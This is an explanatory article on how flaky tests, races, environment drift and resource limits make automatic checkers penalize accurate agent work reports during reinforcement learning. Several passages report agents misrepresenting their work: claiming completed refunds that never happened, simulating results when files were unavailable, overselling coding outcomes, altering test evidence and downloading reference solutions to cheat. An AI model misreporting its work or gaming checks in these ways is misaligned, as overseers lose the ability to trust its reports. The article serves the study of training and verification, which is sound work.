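# False mismatch penalties: how flaky tests and changing environments punish accurate agent reports

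## How an agent's report is checked during training

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, so its output can change files, databases and running services. When it finishes a task, the agent normally writes a report of what it did and what resulted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers rarely follow an agent's individual actions, so the report is the main record of the work for the developer and for any later agent that continues it.

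Developers can train an agent to report accurately by using an automatic checker, which compares the agent's report with test results, logs and the state of the system, and reduces the agent's reward for each disagreement. But the checker is sometimes wrong. A test may fail for reasons unrelated to the code, a server may still be starting up, a software package may have changed since the agent used it, or the checker may compare a sentence with the wrong log file. The checker then marks an accurate statement as wrong, which is called a false mismatch, and the agent loses reward. After many false mismatches, the agent may learn to write vaguer reports or leave things out.

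### Why developers want a check at all

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims of success with the state of the software they worked on. Much of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program checks the final state after each conversation to decide whether the agent did the task. An airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of it, which Advani calls false success. Out of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those failures (36%) the agent's closing message claimed a completed action. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated user can also see the system's state. By model, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

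These are shares of failed runs. Over all runs, false success comes to about 6%.

AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, gives a cleaner measurement in one respect, because the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field and nobody has to interpret its prose. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (76%) had "success" in the field. This figure is a poor guide to agents in general, because the models are of the GPT-4o generation and Advani could use only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail". Both sets of counts also depend on the benchmark's own verdict being correct. If the program that inspects the final state wrongly fails a run, an accurate report of success is counted as a false success.

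Still, other evidence points the same way. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that simulated the result when a file or web address was unavailable, then answered confidently without mentioning the problem. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports they sampled from real coding sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a LessWrong post that draws on the same public dataset, used a much stricter criterion and found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions.

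Advani tested whether a second language model could judge an agent's success by reading the transcript. The test used five judge models and a range of prompts, including one with the full task specification. On tau2-bench, none of the judges scored above 0.65 AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They relied on confident closing language, which false reports of success also contain. *Learning What to Change* (2026), on agents that maintain students' learning records, shows a similar gap. Of 180 trials, 169 passed on content, but only 92 passed a check of the actual state. A useful check therefore has to use evidence beyond the text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, include this requirement in their definition of "verifiable": evidence outside the model's own narrative must be able to settle whether the work succeeded.

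### From sandbox to verdict

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug in how a web service parses dates. It accurately reports that it edited the parser, that all 212 tests passed, that the restarted service is healthy, and that no configuration file changed.

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot damage anything outside. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes the usual setup. The environment starts with a prepared workspace, which may include files, code repositories and running services. The agent acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats this until it stops. A procedure then scores the final state of the workspace, for example by running unit tests.

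That score measures whether the bug is gone, but not whether the report is accurate. To check the report, the trainer has to break it into claims, which are statements that can be checked one at a time. *VeriGraph* (2026) does this with a separate language-model call, which must produce minimal, self-contained statements and add no information of its own. Some sentences need more work than the four above. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) splits a claim like "The bug is fixed" into two parts, that the reported bug is gone and that the fix introduced no new defects. It then restates the first part more concretely, as the claim that the repaired loop processes every intended item exactly once. The original claim is true only if all its parts are true.

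Each claim then needs evidence. For the date-parser report, a checker could use the following.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent edited the parser | Difference between the repository before and after |
| All 212 tests passed | Log of the agent's test run, or a fresh run of the tests |
| The restarted service is healthy | A status query to the service |
| No configuration file changed | Comparison with copies of the files from the start of the task |

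Claims in free-form prose are harder to pair with evidence. *VeriGraph* searches the record of the run for possible evidence, partly by matching numbers, then uses a judge model to assess whether that evidence is relevant to the claim and sufficient to support it.

A check can be far too weak to verify a claim. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly business report that lists a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. A check that only confirms the file exists will pass it. A stricter check can also be wrong, for instance if it reads the wrong column. Agents can also alter the evidence, so *Maco-RL* (2026) restores protected test files before verification in its repository-repair tasks.

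This chain from sandbox to verdict is a schematic, and different systems implement different parts of it. *ClawGym II* scores the workspace but does not check whether the agent described it correctly. *VeriGraph* checks claims one by one to produce an evaluation score. Joining these parts for training also requires a rule that turns verdicts into reward.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next output, given what has happened so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first command to the end of the report. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward rollouts more likely.

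Let the mismatch penalty λ be the amount that the trainer subtracts for each mismatch verdict. The reward is then

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda m$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ scores the work itself and $m$ is the number of claims that the checker judged to be mismatches. Penalties of this form are ordinary practice. *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, penalizes repeated tool calls, overlong reasoning and malformed commands on top of its reward for finishing the task.

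*SENTINEL* trains with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*), and rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the basic version, every token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote in the rollout receives this same advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. So a mismatch verdict on one sentence of the report also counts against the code edits and test commands that came before it.

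Suppose four attempts at the date bug all succeed, with a task reward of 1, and the checker reports a mismatch only for the fourth. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.875 and their standard deviation is about 0.217, so the first three attempts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Using λ = 0.05 would give exactly the same advantages, because the smaller penalty shrinks the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes more generally that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are incorrect. The fourth attempt gets the same advantage whether or not the checker was right about it.

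### The four outcomes, and two ways of naming them

A claim is either accurate or inaccurate, and the checker returns either a match or a mismatch. Some checkers can also return an inconclusive verdict when the evidence does not settle the claim. When match and mismatch are the only verdicts, two probabilities describe the checker. The false mismatch rate α is the probability that it returns a mismatch for an accurate claim, and the detection rate δ is the probability that it returns a mismatch for an inaccurate one.

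An accurate claim therefore costs the agent λα on average, and an inaccurate one costs λδ. The gap between them is λ(δ − α), and this is the average reward for getting a claim right. The quantity

$$J = \delta - \alpha$$

is Youden's index, a standard measure of how informative a yes-or-no test is. At J = 1 the checker is never wrong. At J = 0 accurate and inaccurate claims draw mismatches equally often, and raising λ does nothing to help, since it multiplies zero.

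With illustrative values of α = 0.05 and δ = 0.80, the checker has a decent-looking J of 0.75. It still has a 5% chance of rejecting each of the four accurate claims in the date-parser report. If the errors are independent, the chance that it rejects at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

The same error has opposite names in the literature, depending on what the checker is meant to detect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier meant to detect correct answers, so rejecting a correct one is a "false negative". *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) trains a detector for deception, so flagging an honest output is a "false positive". For claims in a report, both errors are α.

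| Claim | Verdict | Probability | Term in Cai and colleagues | Term in Cundy and Gleave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Match | 1 − α | True positive | True negative |
| Accurate | Mismatch | α | False negative | False positive |
| Inaccurate | Mismatch | δ | True negative | True positive |
| Inaccurate | Match | 1 − δ | False positive | False negative |

Cai and colleagues assume that their two error rates sum to less than 1, which is the same condition as J > 0.

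### Accurate, honest, verified

It is tempting to read a match as "the agent told the truth" and a mismatch as "the agent lied". Neither follows. A claim is accurate if it was true of the state and time it described. It is honest if the agent believed it, on good evidence, when writing it. It is verified if the checker later found agreement. (Belief is not something anyone can read straight off a transcript, so studies look at what the agent's tool outputs and written reasoning contained.)

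Suppose the agent restarted the service and reported that it was healthy without querying it. If the service happens to be healthy, the checker confirms the claim and the agent gets full reward for a guess. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts this as overselling, because the agent asserted a working state that it never observed. Now suppose the agent did query the service, got a healthy response and reported it, but the machine ran out of memory ten minutes later. The checker finds the service down and penalizes the agent for a claim that was honest, and accurate when made. An agent that misreads a garbled log makes an honest but inaccurate claim, and λ is the same for that as for a fabrication, although the rubric separates the two when rating severity.

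Researchers who label reports by hand have had to write rules for these cases. Yang and colleagues count a later check against a claim only if it concerns the same target, conditions and state, and they do not treat missing support as proof that a claim is false. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, counts a final report as unsupported only when records from the building process contradict it, so a later failure on held-out tests is not enough by itself. Nine reports that claimed completion were unsupported under this rule, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure were. The sample is small, but an admission of failure seems hard to contradict, so a mismatch penalty might push agents toward reporting failure.

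"All 212 tests passed" describes one run, and the log of that run shows whether it is true. The LessWrong rubric uses a real case like this as its example of accurate reporting. An agent wrote that all 256 tests passed with 8 deselected, and the tool output gave the same numbers. A checker that reruns the suite tests a different claim, that the tests pass now.

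## Flaky tests: the same code, two verdicts

Suppose the agent's log shows that all 212 tests in the date parser's suite passed. Ten minutes later, the checker reruns the suite on the same files and one test fails. That test starts a server, waits two seconds and sends it a request. The server was ready after one second in the agent's run but took three in the checker's. The agent's claim about its own run is still true, but the checker returns a mismatch.

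A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. Researchers usually find such tests by running them repeatedly. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) count a test as flaky if it passes at least once and fails at least once across repeated runs on unchanged code. They treat crashes and timeouts as failures.

### What makes a test flaky

The slow server is a simplified version of a real case. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) was the first extensive study of the subject. Luo and colleagues read 201 code changes that had probably repaired a flaky test in Apache Software Foundation projects. In one change, to the database HBase, the original test started a server, waited two seconds and then required the server to be online, so it failed whenever the network or the machine was slow. The developers replaced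 the fixed wait with a call that waits until the server responds, and gave the whole test a limit of 180 seconds. Luo and colleagues could identify the cause in 161 of the changes. In 74 of those, as in HBase, the test started background work and used the result before it was ready.

Thread scheduling causes a similar race inside the program under test. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Uber in which a test replaced one function with a mock, a stand-in that records whether the program called it. The program made that call from a separate thread, and nothing forced the test to wait for it. When the test finished first, the mock had recorded no call and the test failed. This was most likely on heavily loaded machines. Uber's repair tool runs a reported test 1,000 times to try to reproduce one failure, so some of these races must be rare. Running hundreds of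 sandboxes at once during training would probably make them more common.

Tests can also interfere with each other through shared state. In MySQL's suite, Berndt and colleagues found a test that counts events in variables that keep their values until the process ends. The first run finds the expected four events and passes. A second run in the same process continues from the old count and fails. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran the tests of 22,352 Python packages 400 times, half of the time in random order, and attributed 59% of the flaky tests to order. Most of those they could analyze (3,168) failed because an earlier test had left something behind, but 738 needed an earlier test to set something up. Tests of the second kind can fail when a checker saves time by running only selected tests. If the date parser's time-zone tests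 rely on an earlier test to load a table of zones, they pass in the agent's full run and fail every time the checker runs them alone.

Some tests depend directly on chance. Gruber and colleagues describe a card-game library whose test shuffles a deck and requires the top card to change. The test occasionally fails because the same card returns to the top. Python also has a less obvious source of randomness. Since version 3.3, it has by default seeded its hash function randomly for security, so the elements of a set can change order between runs. A test that converts a set of accepted date formats to a list and compares it with a fixed list will pass or fail depending on the seed.

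Clocks can also make tests flaky. One test in the Python study schedules a job for every five minutes and requires the next run to be at least a second away. If the test starts at a random moment, it fails about once in 300 runs. Date parsers are especially prone to this problem. A test might parse "today" in UTC and compare the result with the machine's local date. It passes for most of the day, then fails during the hours when the two dates differ.

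Network calls are the last of the common causes. A test for a geocoding library failed because an online map service took longer than ten seconds to answer. Gruber and colleagues manually classified 100 flaky tests that involved neither test order nor faulty infrastructure. They attributed 42 to the network, 37 to randomness, and only 3 to not waiting properly for background work, whereas Luo and colleagues attributed 74 of 161 cases to inadequate waiting. The mix of causes evidently depends heavily on the language and on what the software does.

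Some of these failures come from real bugs. Of the repairs that Luo and colleagues studied, 24% changed the program, sometimes along with the test, and nearly all of those removed a real bug. So the checker's one failure in 212 might come from a race condition in the parser that the agent has just edited. If so, the agent could be wrong that the bug is fixed, even though it accurately reported that all 212 tests passed.

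### Measured rates

Published rates run from zero to nearly 10%, largely because they count different things.

| Where | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, around 2014 | Share of test failures that were spurious | 4.56% |
| Google, continuous integration | Share of runs that failed because of flaky tests | 3.5% |
| Python packages, 2021 | Share of tests | 0.86% |
| MySQL, 2026 | Share of tests | 0.61% |
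| SAP HANA, 2026 | Share of tests | 0.07% |
| SQLite and DuckDB, 2026 | Share of tests | 0% |
| SWE-Gym, 2026 | Share of candidate training tasks | 6.8% |
| SWE-rebench, 2026 | Share of candidate training tasks | 9.4% |

The 4.56% is a figure that Luo and colleagues obtained from Google, where about 73,000 of 1.6 million daily test failures were flaky. It is easy to misread as the chance that a checker errs. Google was testing code that people had just changed, and much of it really was broken. If an agent's code has not changed since its tests passed, a failure in the rerun can't come from a new edit, so a far larger share of the failures will be spurious. The other Google figure, which Berndt and colleagues quote, is closer to what a trainer needs, because it counts whole runs. (Continuous integration is the practice of running the suite automatically whenever someone submits a change.)

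The 0.86% for Python comes from Gruber and colleagues, who found 7,571 flaky tests out of 876,186. Many of these would not affect a checker that runs the full suite in the same order as the agent. Only 952, or 0.11% of all tests, gave different results in a fixed order for reasons inside the project. Another 2,158 failed because of faults in the test infrastructure, for instance when the package installer could not fetch a dependency. The flaky tests were concentrated in 1,006 projects, which had seven or eight each on average, while more than 95% of the packages had none.

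Berndt and colleagues ran the four database systems' existing tests 30 times. To isolate flakiness in the test code, they used separate containers with fixed computing resources, which removes several of the causes above. Thirty runs have a 99% chance of revealing a test that fails 15% of the time, but only a 3% chance of revealing one that fails once in 1,000 runs. The zeros for SQLite and DuckDB therefore don't rule out rare failures.

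The last two rows are the closest to agent training. SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench are collections of programming tasks with executable tests, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both to train a coding agent in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. They first ran each candidate task three more times, with new random seeds and shuffled test order, and discarded tasks whose results varied. In SWE-Gym that removed 166 tasks, mostly because of set order, hash randomization and time-zone conversion. These rates are higher than the others partly because a task fails the screen if any of its tests does, and partly because some of those tests would be stable in a fixed order. On the other hand, three reruns are far fewer than the 170 that Gruber and colleagues estimated are needed, on average, to be 95% confident that a passing test is not flaky. A trainer who skips this screening should expect some percentage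 of tasks to have unreliable tests, and even screening will miss some.

### From one test to a whole suite

A claim such as "all 212 tests passed" depends on every test at once. Suppose each test fails spuriously in 0.1% of runs, independently of the others. The probability that a rerun of the unchanged suite shows at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{212} \approx 0.19$$

So a checker that reruns the suite has a false mismatch rate α of about 19% on this claim, although its α on a claim about any single test is 0.1%. The suite would fail in 2% of reruns if the per-test rate were 0.01%, and in 88% if it were 1%.

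The reverse error is worse. If the slow server appears in the agent's run, the agent accurately reports that 211 tests passed and one failed. Under the same assumptions, the checker's rerun has an 81% chance of passing all 212 tests and contradicting the report. The admissions of failure in *AgentSWE* matched saved records, but rerunning a flaky suite would contradict many accurate admissions.

The 19% is not a reliable estimate for real suites, because flaky tests do not fail independently. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) showed this using an existing dataset of 24 Java projects, each of which had run its full suite 10,000 times. The study grouped flaky tests that tended to fail in the same runs. Of 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) fell into 45 groups, which averaged 13.5 tests each. Two login tests in the Ambari project failed in exactly the same 8 runs out of 10,000,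 each time because a network connection was refused. Networking was a cause in 25 of the groups, and an outside service or library was a cause in 14. However, 12 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had no clear groups. There is also evidence from outside open-source Java. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026), a study of SAP HANA, identified 127 issue reports that each linked to several tests.

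If the 212 tests keep the 0.1% failure rate but fail in the pattern that Parry and colleagues found, three quarters of them (159 tests) form about 12 groups whose members always fail together, and the other 53 fail independently. That makes about 65 independent sources of failure instead of 212, and the chance of at least one failure falls to about 6%. If all the tests depended on a single network connection, it would be 0.1%. The average number of failed tests per run is the same in every case, so with clustering, fewer runs have failures, but more tests fail in those runs. This makes the claim "all 212 tests passed" less likely to be contradicted, since one failure contradicts it as much as 14 do. But if a report lists a dozen features and claims that the tests for each one pass, a single outage can turn all the claims into mismatches, each with a penalty of λ.

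Unlike in the simple model, flakiness can also be concentrated in a few tests, which works against the agent. An average of 0.1% per test can come from 211 stable tests and one that fails in a fifth of all runs. The suite then fails in 20% of reruns, about the same as under independence. Flaky tests are spread unevenly across Python packages, so this pattern may describe real training data better than a uniform rate does. Most tasks would then have an α near zero on test claims, while a few would repeatedly penalize accurate reports.

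Failures also cluster in time. Gruber and colleagues noticed that infrastructure faults often made every run on one machine fail for a short period. During such a period, a checker would contradict a series of accurate reports, and rerunning the tests immediately on the same machine would usually produce the same wrong verdict.

### Tests that the agent wrote itself

Agents often add tests and report something like "I added tests and they pass". Such claims are more exposed to flakiness than claims about an established suite. Luo and colleagues found that 78% of the flaky tests they studied were flaky when first written. Developers have had years to find and fix such tests in an old suite, whereas the agent may have run its new tests only once.

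*CoverUp* (2024), on a system that uses a language model to write Python tests, describes a test that fails at random. The software under test assigned a random blood type to an imaginary person, and the model wrote a test to check that the type was on a list of valid ones. The model had never seen the real list, and it wrote its own with a zero in place of the letter O. The test therefore fails only when the random type is O+ or O−, which is a quarter of all runs if the software draws evenly from the eight types. An agent that runs the test once will usually see it pass, and a checker that reruns it will then contradict the agent one time in four.

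To measure how often generated tests are flaky, Berndt and colleagues had GPT-4o and Mistral Large extend the test files of four database systems, then ran the new tests 30 times. For SAP HANA, 5 of the 1,678 passing tests from GPT-4o were flaky, over four times the rate in the existing suite. For MySQL, GPT-4o's rate was lower than that of the existing tests, and Mistral's was slightly higher. Both models introduced flaky tests for SQLite and DuckDB, where the existing tests had shown no flakiness. Of 115 flaky tests that the researchers inspected, 72 assumed that a query returns its rows in a particular order when the query did not ask for one.

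The models also copied flakiness from the files they were extending. Berndt and colleagues added a line that randomly fails half the time to existing C++ tests, then asked the models for more tests. The line turned up in two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL. This suggests that an agent working in a repository with flaky tests will write more of them. But the total number of flaky tests was small and both models date from 2024, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current agents.

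*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison with more recent data, but uses a weaker measure. It searched test files from real pull requests for code that often goes with flakiness, such as random numbers, fixed sleeps and file access. It found 0.41 such patterns per file in a sample of agent-written files and 0.30 in human-written ones. Agents used more randomness and file access, and slightly fewer fixed sleeps. But a test that opens a file can be stable, and the study reports no rate of flaky tests confirmed by reruns, so it is better evidence of agents' coding habits than of how often their tests change verdict.

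If an agent's own test fails on a rerun, whether that counts as a false mismatch depends on how the agent worded its claim. "The new tests passed when I ran them" is accurate even for the blood-type test. "The new tests pass" is more doubtful, because a reader will wrongly take it to mean that they pass reliably. A penalty for the second claim is at least partly deserved, since the agent wrote the defective test. That reasoning doesn't apply if the flaky test was in the repository before the agent started work.

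### Variation in the grader and variation in the agent

In all the false mismatches so far, the agent's output stays the same while the grader's verdict on it changes. A language model also writes something different each time it attempts a task, so one attempt may fix the date bug while the next breaks the parser. If the tests pass on the first attempt and fail on the second, the agent's output has changed and both verdicts are correct.

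Flaky tests are easy to confuse with agents that behave differently from run to run because people use the same vocabulary for both. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likens the changing outputs of language models to flaky tests. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, defines non-determinism as different outputs from the same agent configuration and treats it as a normal property of agents. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between a test that returns two verdicts and an agent whose actions differ from run to run.

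The distinction matters when estimating α from published figures. For example, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) ran the same unassisted agents twice on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The two outcomes agreed on 84% of tasks for DeepSeek-V3, 80% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 88% for MiniMax-M2.5. Each run was a fresh attempt with a new patch, so the 12% to 20% disagreement is not a measure of how often the tests are unreliable. Even if the grader never errs, an agent that solves a task with probability $p$ will get different outcomes on two attempts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% for $p = 0.9$. The reported disagreement could therefore include some grader error or none.

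Training with GRPO depends on variation between the agent's attempts. If every attempt in a group earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that task. This variation does not cause false mismatches, but variation in the check's verdict on the same work can. To measure the second kind, a trainer has to freeze the workspace and the report after one attempt, run the check on them many times, and count how often the verdict changes. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) applies a version of this method to archived patches.

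## Races and drift: when the state changes before the check

The date-parser report also claims that the restarted service is healthy. A service can go down at any moment, so the verdict on this claim depends on when the checker queries the service.

| Second | Event | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent restarts the service | Down |
| 4 | The service finishes loading | Healthy |
| 6 | The agent queries the service and gets a healthy response | Healthy |
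| 9 | The agent writes its report and stops | Healthy |
| 10 | The trainer closes the sandbox, which kills every process in it | Down |
| 40 | The checker queries the service | Down |

The claim was true at second 6, when the agent observed the service, and still true at second 9, when the agent wrote the report. At second 40, the checker got no response and returned a mismatch. The mismatch is false because the claim was about the state at second 9.

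If the service had crashed by itself at second 8, the claim would have been untrue when the agent wrote it. The agent would still have been honest, but the mismatch verdict would be correct. Only the more careful claim, "the service was healthy when I queried it", is accurate in both cases. Timing can also hurt an agent that reports a problem. If the agent had queried the service at second 2 and stopped, its report that the service did not respond would have been accurate, but a check at second 5 would have contradicted it.

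A trainer therefore has to know the order of the observation, the change, the report and the check. *EnvOS* (2026), on testing agents that operate applications, makes this order part of the test. In one scenario, the application gives the agent a clinic's location, then changes the location on a later request, before the agent makes the booking. If the location had changed before the agent received it, a wrong booking would not show that the agent had relied on outdated information.

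A longer delay makes a false mismatch more likely. Suppose something unrelated to the agent changes the service's state once an hour on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one change within $d$ seconds is

$$1 - e^{-d/3600}$$

which is 1.7% for a delay of one minute and 15% for ten minutes.

### Races between the agent and the checker

In a race, the result depends on which of two events happens first. The slow server in the previous section caused a race inside a test, but races can also occur between the agent's work and the check of its report.

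An agent may leave a job running in the background to copy old logs to an archive, and accurately report that the copying is under way. If the job ends before the checker looks for it, the checker won't find it. Records of the agent's actions can also arrive late. *ClawGym II* trains models inside existing agent programs, which may retry requests and handle errors in the background, so some records of a run may not exist yet when a request ends. A checker that opens the log too early could miss the health query from second 6 and mark the agent's report of it as fabricated.

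Another cause is a stale read, which returns an old value after the true value has changed. Large databases often keep several copies of their data, called replicas, and a change takes longer to reach some copies than others. Programs also keep recent answers in a cache to avoid querying the database again. If an agent updates a customer's record and the checker reads a replica or cache that still holds the old version, the checker will mark the agent's accurate claim as false.

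Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, describes a bug of this kind in a training environment for sales agents. Under load, a simulated customer database returns its state from minutes earlier. The agent makes sensible decisions based on this old data, loses reward, and learns to send routine marketing emails instead of working on sales. The example is a practitioner's illustration and includes no measurements. It differs from a false mismatch because the agent itself reads the old data. Its report would be honest but inaccurate, so a mismatch verdict would be correct even though the agent had no way to know better. The same is true of another bug on the list, in which the environment returns a default value when a call takes too long, and the agent sees a success that may not have happened.

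Often the checker never has access to the agent's sandbox. *Sandman* (2026), on a service that supplies sandboxes for training, describes a common arrangement. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, a record of the agent's code changes, then applies it in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. Both sandboxes start from the same image, a saved copy of a system's files. The patch does not include running processes, so the service the agent restarted is not running in the second sandbox. A checker that queries the service there will get no response, even if the agent did its work correctly. If the checker starts the service first, it can confirm that the new code runs, but not that the agent restarted the service.

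Other agents can also change the state. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, runs one copy of each site for all tasks. As *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) points out, a pull request that one agent submits is visible in every later task. Training with GRPO makes this worse, because many attempts at the same task write to the same pages. Suppose 64 attempts run at once, and each posts one comment to the same thread every ten minutes. The other 63 agents together add a comment about every ten seconds, so an accurate claim about the number of comments will probably be out of date by the time the checker reads it.

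*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) avoided this problem on a related benchmark, VisualWebArena, by excluding tasks such as placing orders and publishing posts. In the remaining 201 tasks, agents only read. This makes the verdicts more reliable, but it also removes the tasks where a report of what the agent changed matters most.

### Drift in packages and networks

Races usually take seconds or minutes. Environment drift can take months, as packages, images, network services or machines change while the agent's work stays the same. Drift can also appear immediately if the checker's environment differs from the agent's.

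Packages are the most common source of drift. Developers build an image from a Dockerfile, a list of instructions that often download software without naming an exact version. The same file can therefore produce a different image a month later, or fail to build. *Taming the Drift* (2026) classified the causes of 1,040 cases of Dockerfile drift and traced 680 of them (65%) to the application's packages and build tools.

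Drift also affects carefully checked benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that had gone through human review and testing before release. The audit repaired 28 tasks, 12 of which had broken because a package, a web service or a website's content had changed. Language models that helped with the audit agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted. Rerunning each task's reference solution, which was known to be correct, was more reliable. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists nine drifted tasks in the same benchmark, only four of which are among Buchanan and colleagues' 12. Which tasks seem to have drifted may depend on when and where someone runs them.

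Good work can still pass a task that has drifted. Drift was the only defect in eight of the 12 tasks. After the repair, agents' pass rate rose on one of the eight, stayed the same on another and fell on six, mostly by about five percentage points. So drift had probably not been causing many false failures there. Agents can try another version when an installation fails, whereas a reference solution is a fixed script. A checker that replays the commands in an agent's log can't adapt either, so drift could stop the replay even if the agent would have found a way around it.

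The largest fall was from 53% to 37%, on a document-formatting task. A broken build had left the checker without the correct answer to compare against, so it had accepted outputs it should have rejected. Drift can therefore lower the detection rate δ as well as raise the false mismatch rate α.

An environment can also be wrong for a particular solution. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) notes that a patch may change which packages a project needs. If the trainer prepares the environment without reading the new requirements, a valid patch will fail.

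Network rules cause similar failures. Trainers have good reason to block the network, because agents use it to cheat. *LEGO-RL* (2026), on a training system for coding agents, reports that agents downloaded the reference solution in 1.9% of cases before the developers installed a firewall. The paper also lists graders that need network access among the faults that can keep the reward from reflecting what the agent did. In the pipeline described in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), for example, an agent prepares the test environment with network access, and a verifier later runs the tests offline. The agent's instructions require the image to contain everything the tests need. Without that precaution, a test that downloads a file would pass during preparation and fail in the check.

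*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives figures from actual reinforcement learning. Its developers saw rewards rise slowly and first blamed the learning algorithm. They then audited a sample of early rollouts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. In one bug, settings from the sandbox's startup replaced system settings, so some verifiers read the wrong values, which corrupted the verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples. Separately, nearly full disks slowed the sandboxes so much that timeouts spoiled 6% to 7% of rollouts. After repairs, both rates fell below 1%, and the overall sandbox error rate fell below 2%. The developers do not separate good work that the verifier rejected from bad work that it accepted, so the 6% to 7% of corrupted verdicts is not an estimate of α.

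### Processor, memory and time limits

A program can fail because the machine has too little memory, even if its code is correct. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem, which began when errors in the company's infrastructure caused up to 6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks to fail. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a hard limit and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment.

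Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict limit to no limit, and kept the model, the tasks and the surrounding software the same.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount as a hard limit | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

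Tripling the limit prevented nearly two thirds of the errors but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further increased success by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let agents use previously impossible methods, such as installing large packages. The 6-point gain therefore came from both fewer false failures and better work. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repository repairs that needs less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure this.

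Anthropic's experiment used a new attempt each time, so it does not measure how often the same work gets a different verdict. An accurate report can be penalized when the agent and the checker have different resource limits. If the 212 tests briefly need 5 gigabytes of memory, they will pass in an agent's sandbox that has 8 gigabytes and crash in a checker's sandbox that has 4.

The Terminal-Bench audit found similar limits in the benchmark itself, where eight of the 28 repaired tasks had problems with resources or other parts of the environment. Buchanan and colleagues also excluded roughly 27% of trials from one analysis because of infrastructure failures such as sandbox crashes and login errors. This is far more than Anthropic's 5.8%, though the two figures cover different systems and kinds of failure. Of the remaining trials that ran out of time, 11.8% still passed the tests. In these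 cases the agent did the work but may not have had time to write its report, so a checker should not treat a missing report as an attempt to hide something.

### Running the same patches again

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* addresses the question that Anthropic's experiment leaves open. The researchers reran the tests under different conditions on patches that coding agents had already written. They measured verdicts on patches rather than on reports, so their results apply to a claim like "all tests passed" only if the checker reruns the tests to verify it.

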